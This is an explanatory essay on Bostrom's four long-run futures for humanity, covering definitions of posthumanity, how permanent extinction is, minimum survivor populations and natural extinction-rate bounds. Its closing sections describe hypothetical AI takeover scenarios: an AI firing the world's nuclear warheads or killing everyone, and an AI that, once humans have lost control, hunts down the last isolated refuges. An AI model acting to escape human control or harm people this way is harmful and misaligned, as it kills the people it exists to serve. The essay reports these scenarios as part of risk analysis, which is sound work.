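# Extinction, repeated collapse, plateau or posthumanity as humanity's long-run future

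## The four families and what has to be judged

Humanity's long-run future is the broad course that the species and its civilization could take over thousands of years or more. For most of history it was a religious subject. Hegel, Kant and Marx gave their own accounts of it, and science fiction writers later did too. A small literature, most of it from the 1990s onward, treats it as a factual question that people can answer more or less correctly. One example is *The Future of Humanity* (2009) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It sorts the possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

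A family here is a class of futures that share the same broad course of technological and economic capability over time. This classification ignores nearly all other differences, so two futures with opposite governments, religions and moralities belong to the same family if their capability follows the same path.

### The diagram

Bostrom draws each future as a line on a graph. The horizontal axis is time, with 2007, the year of his first draft, marked on it. The vertical axis is technological development, which he defines broadly as all the useful know-how that people can pass on through culture, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count along with tractors. The graph has three zones. The lowest is pre-human. The middle one is the human condition, which runs from the bare survival of the species up to the posthuman condition, where life would differ radically from anything humans have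 known. One of Bostrom's tests for the posthuman condition is a life expectancy above 500 years.

Bostrom graphs capability rather than happiness or justice because he thinks most of the differences between modern lives and those of hunter-gatherers trace back to technology in this wide sense. In his view, technology shapes much of the context in which everything else happens, though it doesn't determine everything. He avoids the word "progress" because a higher point on the graph isn't necessarily a better future, and even a horrible future can have the highest level of capability.

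The graph is a sketch without units. Bostrom redraws it once with both axes rescaled, which shrinks the human condition to a thin strip and makes any line that stays inside it forever look peculiar. This is only weak evidence against such lines, because the strip's thickness depends on how one draws the axis. His main argument against them is about probabilities.

### The four families

**Extinction.** The line drops below the human zone because the human species has ended and nothing continues it. Homo sapiens would also be gone if humans gradually turned into another form of life, but Bostrom treats that case under posthumanity. One extinction scenario is an engineered virus as contagious as influenza and as deadly as HIV, though it would have to reach everybody. Bostrom points out that a pandemic could kill 95% of the world's population without causing extinction if a few groups isolated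 themselves in time.

**Recurrent collapse.** The line swings up and down but never leaves the human zone. Each fall is a global collapse, meaning a large and lasting worldwide loss of the institutions, industry and technology that sustain modern civilization, and each time the survivors rebuild. For example, a nuclear war might destroy industry everywhere. The survivors farm, their descendants recover the lost science over some centuries, somebody builds the bomb again, and another war follows, in an endless cycle. Nothing in the historical record closely matches this, because every collapse so far has been local and other societies carried on. It would also take an unusual cause to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that see it coming, without ever killing off the species.

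In a **plateau**, the line levels off permanently inside the human zone. It might do so at about the present height, which Bostrom finds implausible at a time of such rapid change, or after much further growth. He describes one way this could happen in a second, much shorter *The Future of Humanity*, written for a companion to the philosophy of technology. In the past, a country that stopped growing fell behind rivals that could invade it or force it to reform. A single world order with one decision-maker at the top would have no rivals. If new surveillance and policing tools also protected that order against revolt, a decision to stop growth could last.

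**Posthumanity.** The line rises above the human zone, which may take a few years or many thousands. Bostrom's most detailed scenario is uploading, in which technicians scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. An uploaded person would not age and might be copied in minutes or hours, so the population could grow very quickly. A future counts as posthuman if life has changed radically enough, whatever the cause, even if human biology stays the same.

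Each family describes the whole course of humanity's future, so one global collapse does not put a future in the recurrent collapse family. If the survivors rebuild and their descendants go on to upload themselves, the future belongs to posthumanity. If a later collapse kills everyone, it belongs to extinction. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse from which the survivors would never rebuild, and he gives this outcome no family of its own. By its shape, it is a plateau at a very low level.

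### How far ahead to look

Bostrom sets a horizon of about 100,000 years for extinction. He wants a very long but not astronomically long period, to keep the physical limits on life in the universe out of the discussion. He also thinks a few hundred or a few thousand years might be enough for any of the four courses to happen.

The choice of horizon matters because small risks add up. If the probability of leaving a state, its exit chance, is a constant p per century, the probability of still being in that state after n centuries is (1 − p)^n. Suppose, for illustration, that a stable world regime has an exit chance of 1 in 1,000 per century. The probability that it is still in place after a thousand years is 99%, and most people would call it a plateau. With the same exit chance, the probability falls to 37% after 100,000 years and to about 1 in 22,000 after a million.

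Published estimates of risk are hard to compare for the same reason. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%. He also cites his own 2002 paper, where he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. In the longer essay of 2009 he says this figure has no time limit, but in the shorter essay he applies it to the present century, which is a much more alarming claim. Since even an author can be inconsistent about the period his own estimate covers, it is worth checking the period before using any estimate.

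### Extinction and existential catastrophe

That 25% refers to existential catastrophe, not extinction. An existential catastrophe (Bostrom also says "disaster") is an event that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cuts its potential for desirable development. The two ideas overlap, but each covers cases the other leaves out. Homo sapiens could disappear after giving rise to new forms of intelligent life that carry on what was valuable in humanity, and Bostrom would not count that as a catastrophe. A sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be a catastrophe, though billions of people might live under it.

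The four families are distinguished by where capability goes, and whether a future is an existential catastrophe is a separate question that depends partly on values. Extinction without successors is always an existential catastrophe. Whether a plateau is one depends on what one thinks humanity could otherwise have become. Someone who hopes for a civilization spread over many stars will see a permanent, contented farming world as an enormous loss, while someone who thinks a good human life is already about as good as life gets may see no loss in it. Posthuman futures can also be catastrophes, since high capability doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it well.

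### Permanent, transient, attractor

A future can "last" in several senses, and the mathematics of random processes has precise terms for them. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the example of a drunk man on a street. At each corner he walks one block left or right with equal probability. His home is at one end of the street and a bar is at the other, and he stays at whichever he reaches first.

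Home is a permanent state, which mathematicians call absorbing, because once he is there he never leaves. A street corner between home and the bar is a transient state, which he will eventually leave for good with probability one. Suppose the street is four blocks long and he starts in the middle. Every two blocks he walks, he has a 50% chance of reaching one of the ends, so after twenty blocks the chance that he is still outside is below 1 in 1,000, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. The general proof in LibreTexts works the same way. If the chance of avoiding every permanent state over some fixed number of steps is at most p, where p is less than one, then the chance over twice as many steps is at most p², and so on.

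A transient state can last a very long time, as it could for a man on a street a million blocks long. The proof also assumes that the odds at each corner never change and that every corner has some route to a permanent state, and human history may not meet these conditions. A civilization that got steadily better at protecting its way of life would break the first assumption, and a plateau with no way out would break the second.

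An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, toward which a system moves from many different starting points. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *attractor* illustrates this with a ball on a smooth landscape, which rolls away from hills and toward a basin. Recurrent collapse could in principle be an attractor, if civilizations that started from very different conditions all ended up in the same cycle of collapse and recovery.

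People make a harmful mistake when they confuse "attractor" with "permanent", because showing that many paths lead toward a future doesn't show that it will last. A state can draw in many histories and still lose them eventually, just as a hard enough kick will send the ball over the rim of the basin. A state can also be permanent but attract almost nothing, like a deep, narrow hole in the middle of a plain, where a ball that happens to fall in will stay.

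### Older cyclical views

The idea that history is cyclical is far older than Bostrom's second family. He finds it in the dharmic religions, among the ancient Mayans and many of the ancient Greeks, and, in the modern West, above all in Nietzsche. A respectable argument for it is that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either freeze in one of them or return to earlier ones. If the world were such a system and had existed forever, it would by now be frozen or repeating itself.

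Bostrom replies that the world has not existed forever. On the standard account, the universe began 13.7 billion years ago (his figure), and its entropy, roughly its disorder, has been rising since, which gives its history a direction. The human species is about 200,000 years old, far too young to have gone through all its possible conditions.

This rules out eternal recurrence as a description of the past. It doesn't rule out recurrent collapse, which needs no infinite past and could begin with the next global collapse. As Bostrom himself points out, the steep growth of recent centuries doesn't rule out such a cycle either, because we would also see growth during the rising part of a cycle.

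### The technological completion conjecture

The scheme also relies on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture, which is the main argument against the plateau family. It holds that if research and development never effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares this to pouring sand into a large box, where the box is the set of all possible capabilities and the sand is research effort. Where the sand is poured determines which corners fill first, but the whole box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

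The conjecture is only about having a capability, so it doesn't imply that anyone will use it. Bostrom describes two ways it could be false. Some physically possible capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would ever reach it, or people might never develop a capability that they could, even while research continues elsewhere. One can also accept the conjecture but think that research will at some point effectively stop, in which case its condition isn't met. If a posthuman condition is physically possible, as Bostrom thinks it is, anyone who believes in a permanent plateau has to accept at least one of these three possibilities.

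Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of why experts disagree about the future of AI, read Bostrom's essay as a conditional forecast that humanity will reach the posthuman condition if present technological trends continue indefinitely and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, is feasible. They are right that he claims this outcome is likely rather than destined, unlike the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who treats exponential growth as close to a law of the universe. But their conditions are stricter than those of Bostrom's conjecture, under which humanity will eventually gain all the important capabilities that technology can provide even if research slows to a crawl, as long as it doesn't stop. Superintelligence is also only one of several routes to the posthuman condition.

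Fisher and Severini describe a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. Even if Modis is right, the curve would produce a plateau in Bostrom's sense only if it flattened below the posthuman level and stayed flat. Evidence that innovation is getting more expensive is much more relevant to when humanity might leave the human zone than to whether it ever will.

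### The order of judgments

The boundary of the posthuman condition has to be set first, because moving it moves futures from one family to another. A world in which people routinely live to 300 is a high plateau if the line is at 500 years, but posthuman if the line is at 200. The next step is to judge whether a future in each family could be permanent or has an exit chance that will sooner or later end it. The futures that the scheme leaves out come third, since a claim that only certain families last is weak if the list of families is incomplete. Likelihoods come last because a probability needs a definite outcome and a definite horizon, which the earlier judgments supply.

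## Setting the boundary of the posthuman condition

Two forecasters who agree on everything that will happen in the next 10,000 years could still disagree about whether it is a plateau or a transition to posthumanity, if they set the boundary of the posthuman condition in different places.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom calls a civilization's condition posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

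- a population of more than 1 trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large fraction of people whose mental abilities exceed the current human maximum by over two standard deviations
- almost total control, for most people most of the time, over what they see, hear and otherwise sense
- human psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

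Meeting one criterion is enough for a posthuman condition, and this doesn't require modifying human nature. For example, people with bodies and brains just like ours could meet the sensory criterion by spending most of their time in very good virtual reality. Bostrom concedes that the definition is vague and arbitrary, but excuses this on the grounds that the rest of his essay is at least as schematic.

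Some of the thresholds are easier to reach than they seem. World life expectancy was 67 when Bostrom wrote, so the 500-year threshold would require more than a sevenfold increase. But he points out that a person who kept a 20-year-old's risk of death at every age could expect to live about a thousand years. A complete cure for aging would therefore raise life expectancy well above the threshold, while a treatment that doubled lifespans would leave it far below. The population threshold of a trillion people is about 120 times the present population, and steady growth of 1% a year would reach it in about 480 years.

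The cognitive threshold is much higher. If intelligence followed a bell curve exactly, the most able of 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, and the threshold would be at about 8.3, or an IQ of roughly 225. No existing test can measure that. Bostrom doesn't say how many people make up a "large fraction".

By Bostrom's account, there are at least a thousand times as many people now as there were before developments like language and agriculture transformed human life. Growth from today's population to a trillion would be a smaller multiple. By the same proportional standard, a Pleistocene hunter could say that we became posthuman long ago. The list needs a fixed point of comparison, so "current" has to mean roughly 2007, when he circulated the draft. If the date kept moving forward, each generation would be compared with its own most intelligent people,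 and a slow rise in intelligence might never meet the criterion.

The last item makes the list open-ended, so anyone who predicts a permanent plateau has to hold that neither the five specific changes nor anything comparable will ever happen. Bostrom relies on this when he considers a world that permanently gives up technological development. He suspects that if enforcing the ban required mind control or intensive global surveillance, those tools might themselves change life enough to make the result posthuman.

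In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) thinks the population figure is too narrow when applied beyond our own species. He grants that a trillion may be a useful benchmark for mammals that evolved on Earth, but an alien civilization could have just as much control over its environment with far fewer members, and a hive mind would have a population of one. Because the trillion is only one way to qualify, this is not a serious problem. A sufficiently powerful hive mind could still qualify through cognition or the last item.

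### Capacities and radical enhancement

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008), published a year earlier, instead applies the word to individual beings. It defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond the maximum that any current human can reach without new technology. The capacities Bostrom lists are healthspan (the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion, which includes enjoying life and responding suitably to events and other people. He has some sympathy for dropping the word "posthuman" because it so often confuses people.

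The same people can be posthuman under one definition but not the other. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine celebrating a 170th birthday and feeling stronger than ever. Anyone that healthy at 170 has a posthuman healthspan, but a whole society of such people might fall well short of a 500-year life expectancy. Conversely, people who lived for a thousand years and spent the last 900 in nursing homes would satisfy the 2009 list, but their healthspan would be no better than ours.

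The philosopher Nicholas Agar draws a similar line, mainly to warn people against crossing it. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes his distinction between moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or close to the present human range, and radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Agar's benchmarks are the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Blackford says people could argue about whether a runner who takes a drug and covers 100 metres in 9.2 seconds is radically enhanced, but not about one who keeps up with a cheetah.

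In *Humanity's End*, Agar argues against several proposals for radical enhancement, including ones to add thousands of years to human lives. According to a review of his later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it doesn't matter to him whether people acquire an ability through genes, environment or brain implants. One of the review's examples, running a marathon in fifteen minutes, would be a radical enhancement but doesn't fit well under healthspan, cognition or emotion. However, Agar's term applies only where somebody has been improved, so a machine built from scratch wouldn't be an enhanced human, even though it could be a posthuman being under a literal reading of Bostrom's 2008 definition.

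The reviewer objects that computers have already taken human intellectual abilities far beyond anything possible at the end of the eighteenth century. If tools outside the body count, humanity crossed this boundary some time ago. If they don't, a device could make someone radically enhanced if it were implanted but not if they carried it in a pocket, and it seems strange for the classification of humanity's future to depend on that difference. The cognitive item on Bostrom's list is ambiguous in the same way, because he doesn't say whether a person's capacities include those of the AI they use.

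### Leaving the human network

The philosopher David Roden draws the boundary without referring to capacities. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) starts from the observation that people and their technology depend on each other. He calls the whole network of biological humans, languages, legal codes, cities and machines the "Wide Human". A thing belongs to the network if it needs the network in order to keep functioning and also contributes to it, so domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes are all "wide humans".

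He defines a posthuman by two conditions. First, it must descend from the network, through biology, technology or a mixture of both. Second, technical change must have taken it out of the network, or it must descend from something that left in this way. To leave, it must be able to sustain itself and reproduce without human society.

Roden ignores capacities because posthumans might lose some. He imagines descendants who share thoughts directly, stop using language, and eventually can't hold the kind of belief that a sentence expresses. It's hard to call that an enhancement, though such people might be more alien to us than a healthy 900-year-old genius. He also rejects Agar's suggestion that posthumans would be a population that no longer interbreeds with humans. Reproductive barriers will matter less if technicians can move genes between species, and they don't apply to beings that don't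 reproduce sexually.

On this definition, ability alone doesn't make an AI system posthuman. Roden excluded the AI of his time because it needed people to build and maintain it and other human equipment to power it. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) similarly treats a robot as a wide human as long as its existence depends on its human-related functions. However, the definition is little help in forecasting. Roden thinks people may only find out which technologies can cause a disconnection when one is already in prospect, and that some disconnections might be gradual or incomplete.

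### Human nature

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) says in *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk on his book of the same name, that equal rights rest on an empirical observation that people around the world are not very different from one another. He worries that rich parents could make this false by using biotechnology to give their children genetic advantages. In the first chapter of the book (Macmillan), he argues that the most significant threat from biotechnology is that it may alter human nature and so begin a "posthuman" stage of history.

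Fukuyama's main illustration is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which drugs, conditioning and selective breeding have abolished depression, loneliness and social conflict. The citizens are healthy and content, but they no longer have families, strive for anything or make hard moral choices. He thinks Huxley was right to see a loss of humanity in this. The same society is posthuman on Bostrom's list because psychological suffering has become rare, even though it does not have long lives, a huge population or superhuman minds.

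It is much harder to say how much human nature has to change before people count as posthuman. Fukuyama is uneasy even about Prozac and Ritalin, which doctors were already prescribing when he wrote. He raises the objection that today's human traits are products of evolution, which is still going on, so it isn't clear why they should set the standard. He answers that human nature is real and has given the species a stable continuity. Even if he is right, this doesn't settle where the human stage of history ends.

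### Five test cases

Applying each definition to the same futures makes the differences easier to see. In the AI case, people keep their present bodies, minds and lifespans. In the elite case, 1% of humanity has healthy thousand-year lives and minds far beyond Einstein's, and everyone else stays as they are. In the final case, the machines maintain and reproduce themselves.

| Is it posthuman? | Bostrom's list | Bostrom's capacities | Agar's radical enhancement | Roden's disconnection | Fukuyama's human nature |
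|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-year lives in an otherwise familiar society | Yes | Yes, if people stay healthy | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A trillion AI instances serving unchanged humans | Yes, if the instances are persons | Perhaps the instances, not the humans | No | No | No |
| Uploaded minds | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the person survives uploading | Only if they can do without human society | Probably |
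| A small enhanced elite | Probably not | The elite only | The elite only | Not unless the elite can leave | Yes |
| Machines with no humans left | Yes, if the machines are persons | Yes, if they are capable enough | No | Yes | No human nature remains |

Most of these answers are inferences from the definitions, but Bostrom does discuss uploading. He says it would almost certainly produce a posthuman condition, for example by increasing population, life expectancy or people's control over their sensory input. Agar treats thousand-year lives as a radical enhancement.

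The thousand-year case is "unclear" for Fukuyama because he would doubt that the society could stay familiar. In his talk, he describes a great-great-grandfather competing for a job with his own great-great-grandchildren. He thinks most people form their view of the world by about 30 and then keep it, so politics and even economics often change only when a generation dies. If that's right, Bostrom's 500-year threshold would mark a deep social change as well as a large number. But that change would still differ from the loss of a shared human nature, which Fukuyama fears most.

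Bostrom's list measures how far development has gone but not who has inherited it, so it doesn't settle how to classify a future of machines without humans. He says that if humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth, its fate would strictly not be part of humanity's future. Machines that humans designed have a better claim to be a continuation of humanity than such a species would, but the level of capability on his graph can't show whether that claim succeeds. A high level of capability after the last human dies could belong to the posthumanity family or the extinction family, depending on whether the machines count as a continuation.

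### All persons or only humans

Bostrom's wording is inconsistent about who counts. The population criterion refers to persons and the sensory one to people, but the suffering one refers to human suffering. This hardly matters if humans are the only persons, but with a trillion AI instances, whether the posthuman condition had been reached would depend on whether they counted.

If each instance is a person, the world in the test case passes the population threshold immediately. Humans would then be less than 1% of all persons, so AI systems would also largely determine whether the world meets any criterion that refers to most people or a large fraction of them. For example, if each instance existed for an hour and counted as a person who then died, average life expectancy would fall to little more than an hour, even though humans still lived to about 73 on average. Anyone using the criterion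 also has to decide whether a model that runs a million conversations at once is one person or a million.

If only humans count toward the trillion, AI systems don't, and neither do uploads unless they are still human in the relevant sense. Bostrom can't intend this, since he cites population size as one reason why uploading would be posthuman. "Persons" is therefore the better reading, and AI systems should count only if they are persons.

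Even if they aren't, they may still make the world posthuman. A trillion AI workers would be about 120 for every human being, and it is hard to believe that human life would stay much the same. If work, wealth and government changed as profoundly as they would with a 500-year life expectancy, the last item on the list would apply. Bostrom similarly says that uploads would have large practical effects whether or not they are conscious, though consciousness would matter to the value of such a future. So one can often decide whether a civilization has left the human range of capability without first settling whether its machines are conscious.

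### Most people or only a few

A small posthuman elite would probably fail all of Bostrom's specific tests for a posthuman condition. Life expectancy is an average, and a small group barely moves it. If 1% of people could expect to live 1,000 years and the rest 73, the average would be 82. The long-lived would have to be about 46% of the population for the average to reach 500. The criteria on cognition and sensory control also require a large fraction or a majority of people to meet them. The elite could still qualify under the last item if it transformed the lives of everyone else, for example by ruling them.

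In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) asks what rights enhanced people would claim against those left behind. That question becomes urgent long before enhanced people are a majority, because a ruling caste has never needed to be large.

If a future counted as posthuman only when everyone had changed, one unenhanced village would be enough to make it count as human. Blackford recounts that the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that humanity might split, with one part perfecting ordinary human life and the other trying to move beyond it. Under a majority rule, such a future could become posthuman without any individual changing, because the posthuman branch grew faster. This could happen quickly if its members could copy themselves. A million uploads whose number doubled every year would outnumber 8 billion humans within 13 years and pass a trillion within 20.

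### How definitions change the odds

Lowering the threshold for posthumanity can never make it less likely, because every future that meets a higher threshold also meets a lower one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that life expectancy will ever exceed 500 years and a 60% chance that it will ever exceed 150. Lowering the threshold from 500 to 150 years doubles the probability of posthumanity, even though the forecaster's views about medicine haven't changed. Most of the increase comes from futures previously classed as a plateau.

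Adding more ways to qualify has the same effect. If there were five independent criteria, each with a 20% chance of being met, the chance of meeting at least one would be 67%. If all five were always met together, it would stay at 20%. The true effect lies somewhere between, because the real criteria are surely related: the same advances in AI or biology could satisfy several of them. Still, part of the case against a permanent plateau comes from the length of Bostrom's list and the open-ended clause that closes it. Readers who find his conclusion convincing can test whether it holds under each criterion alone.

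### Which boundary to use

Bostrom's list is the right one for sorting scenarios into his four families, which concern the capability of whole civilizations. The baseline should stay at 2007, "persons" should include any AI systems that are persons, and a small minority should count only if it changes life for everyone else.

Agar's distinction and Bostrom's capacities are more useful to someone deciding whether to accept a treatment, since a world population of a trillion has no bearing on whether living to 170 would be good for her. Roden's boundary suits the question whether machines could carry on without us, which matters to anyone worried about losing control of them. Fukuyama's is the most useful for a legislature that has to protect equal rights as abilities begin to diverge.

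Forecasters should pick one measurable criterion, such as a world life expectancy above 500 years, and set a date for it. Without such terms, people betting on "posthumanity" would probably end up arguing over whether some change was comparable to the others on the list.

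## Judging whether extinction is final

Whether extinction is final depends partly on what has to end before a future counts as extinction. Extinction seems to be the only family of futures whose permanence needs no argument, because extinct species don't come back by themselves. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99.9% of the species that ever lived on Earth are extinct.

### Dying out and turning into something else

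Bostrom's extinction family covers only dying out without any "meaningful replacement or continuation", not gradual change into another form of life. A species that changes can pass its knowledge and tools to its descendants, so the line on his graph need not fall. If those descendants later died out, the whole course would still end in extinction.

Much depends on the word "meaningful", which he doesn't define. The philosopher Émile Torres (2023) draws finer distinctions in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Terminal extinction means Homo sapiens disappears forever, whatever comes afterwards. Final extinction means it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. If genetically engineered descendants gradually replaced us, our extinction would be terminal but not final. The same is true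 if an AI killed everybody and then made paperclips forever, because the AI would be our successor. Someone who thinks the AI isn't conscious, and that a world without conscious beings has no value, would also consider this a normative extinction.

The meanings of these terms vary. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres reserves "terminal" for cases without successors and uses "phyletic extinction" for the change into a new species. The 2023 definitions work better for cases involving machines because they separate what happens to humans from what comes after them.

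### Whether successors make up for the loss

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some people think only the process is bad, since it hurts and kills people, while nobody would be around to suffer from the state. Others think the state is also bad, and perhaps far worse, because everyone who would have lived later never will. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends everything that could have come later.

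Someone who objects only to how extinction happens would judge a machine takeover by what it did to people. On this view, having successors wouldn't make a massacre less bad, and a slow, voluntary decline in births would be harmless even if nothing followed. On Parfit's view, successors matter enormously because they could have the good lives that humans would otherwise have had. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, goes further and argues that we may have strong reason to replace our species with artificial creatures if their lives would be significantly better and we would sacrifice comparatively little. Someone who values Homo sapiens for its own sake would count its end as a loss whatever came next.

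Torres thinks many people who warn about extinction from AI don't ultimately care about terminal extinction. That may be true of some, but welcoming successors doesn't imply it. A person can hope for posthuman descendants and still think it monstrous to kill 8 billion people to get them.

### Whether anything could come back

Once no humans are left to reproduce, extinction is normally permanent. However, a machine civilization that had kept human genomes or frozen embryos might be able to deliberately revive the species by growing new humans and raising them. Torres defines terminal extinction as lasting forever, so an extinction reversed in this way would not have been terminal.

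If there is no successor, intelligence might still evolve again. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) say in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Whether that is long enough depends on how much other life dies. A plague that killed only humans would leave apes and many other clever animals. After a catastrophe that left only simple microbes, evolution would have to start almost from scratch. By Bostrom's chronology, complex cells took 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones, and the first multicellular organisms took another 1.4 billion. At that pace, the Earth would become uninhabitable long before intelligence could evolve again.

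Intelligence having evolved once is weak evidence that it would evolve again, because observers only exist where it has evolved. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a constant chance of evolving each year and takes 500 million years on average. It would then have an 86% chance of returning within a billion years, but only a 1 in 5,000 chance within Bostrom's horizon of 100,000 years. Its return could reduce what the universe loses when humans die out, but it wouldn't restore humanity's future, because the new history would belong to another species.

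Terminal extinction is permanent unless somebody revives the species. Final extinction is permanent for humanity and its descendants, though intelligence might reappear on Earth. Normative extinction is the least certain to be permanent, because machines that lack consciousness might later acquire it or build something that has it. Anyone who thinks such a future would stay worthless forever needs a reason why neither would ever happen.

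### The last few thousand people

Whether extinction is final matters only if the population first reaches zero, or falls so low that the survivors can't keep it going. A pandemic that killed 95% of today's 8 billion people, as in Bostrom's example, would leave 400 million, twice the world's population in the year 1. Even if 99.94% died, as many people would be left as were alive 10,000 years ago, around the beginning of agriculture.

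Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reckons in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Other estimates of the minimum run from about 150 to 40,000. If it is 5,000, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.99994% of humanity to prevent recovery.

Even a large number of survivors may not be enough, though, because they have to be able to find one another. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a town of 20,000 would have two survivors. An island community of 5,000 that the disease never reached would have a far better chance of sustaining a population. A nuclear submarine can stay underwater for months, which would protect its crew from an outbreak on land, but about 150 people, most of them men, are a poor basis for a new population, and they have to come ashore when the food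 runs out. On land, stocks that could feed everyone alive today for four months could feed a surviving 5% for more than six years, if the food kept and people could get to it. Whether such groups could then rebuild a civilization is a separate question.

Having many refuges makes extinction much less likely if their fates are independent. Suppose there are 100 isolated communities, each large enough to carry on alone, and each has a 95% chance of dying out. The chance that all 100 die out is only 0.6%. But if a single cause reaches all of them, the number of communities makes no difference.

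This is why some terrible disasters are less likely to cause extinction than they seem. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. They thought a combination of engineered diseases could be close to 100% lethal, but communities would isolate themselves, and extinction would require someone or something to reach them. The team was more worried about certain industrial greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

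*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, describes "mirror bacteria" as another threat that isolation might not stop. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life, and biologists have called for a halt to work on them. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, so they could destroy an isolated group's food as well as infect its members. The review also considers disasters that happen together or in sequence, such as an asteroid that nobody can divert because a nuclear war has ruined the countries that could have done it. It still concludes that total extinction is "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

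### What 200,000 years of survival show

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that Homo sapiens has survived for at least 200,000 years to estimate the natural risk. This covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of, which adding up the probabilities of asteroids, volcanoes and other listed hazards might miss. The paper assumes a constant extinction rate μ per year, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and then looks for the rates that would make such a long survival very improbable.

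Their most cautious cutoff is a survival probability of one in a million. Setting e^(−μt) to that value, with t at 200,000 years, gives an annual extinction rate μ of 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. With a cutoff of one in ten, the bound is 1 in 87,000 a year. If the record starts with the genus Homo 2 million years ago, the one-in-ten cutoff gives 1 in 870,000 a year. These are upper bounds, so the true rate could be far lower.

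These ceilings are less reassuring over Bostrom's horizon. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of extinction within 100,000 years is 68%, and at 1 in 870,000 it is 11%. The case that nature is unlikely to end us in that time therefore depends heavily on the longer record, which covers the whole genus Homo. The genus has survived for two million years, but Homo erectus and Homo habilis are extinct. Its survival is good evidence about how often our lineage ends without successors, and weaker evidence about how long one species in it lasts. A high estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is below the two looser ceilings but above the tightest.

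The method is also open to the objection that only survivors can apply it. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous those years were.

To address this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add another random event to the model: early humans becoming able to study their own record. They then consider only histories in which this happens before extinction. In the simplest version, the event has the same chance of happening every year. Even if that chance is tiny, the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two, and the most cautious one rises by a factor of only about 1.2.

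This is because a species in great danger can take the step only if it does so quickly. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step typically takes a million. Almost every such species dies out before taking the step, but the few that take it do so after about 1,000 years, so their past is short, unlike that of humans.

This reply fails if the step can't come early. It holds in two other versions of the model, one where the chance of the step rises over time and one where several steps have to happen in order, unless an early arrival is almost impossible. In the last version the step takes a fixed period, and if that period is close to 200,000 years, our survival is no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behavior became widespread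 in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. A process whose timing varied by more than 100,000 years was probably not on a fixed schedule. But art is a long way from science, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The objection is weaker for events long before humans, and these also fit a low rate. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million.

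None of this applies to dangers that are new or growing. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the record doesn't show how old hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough comparison with human-made risk, using President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the risk of extinction in 1962 was still more than four times their most cautious ceiling for natural risk.

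### Where AI differs

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system might search for survivors. The fates of separate refuges would then no longer be independent, because the system could use what it learned from finding one group to find the next. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), adds that once humans had lost control for good, such a system could take as long as it needed to reach the last of them. This is a good answer to the argument from scattered survivors, but it assumes that humans have already lost control and that the AI can keep itself running.

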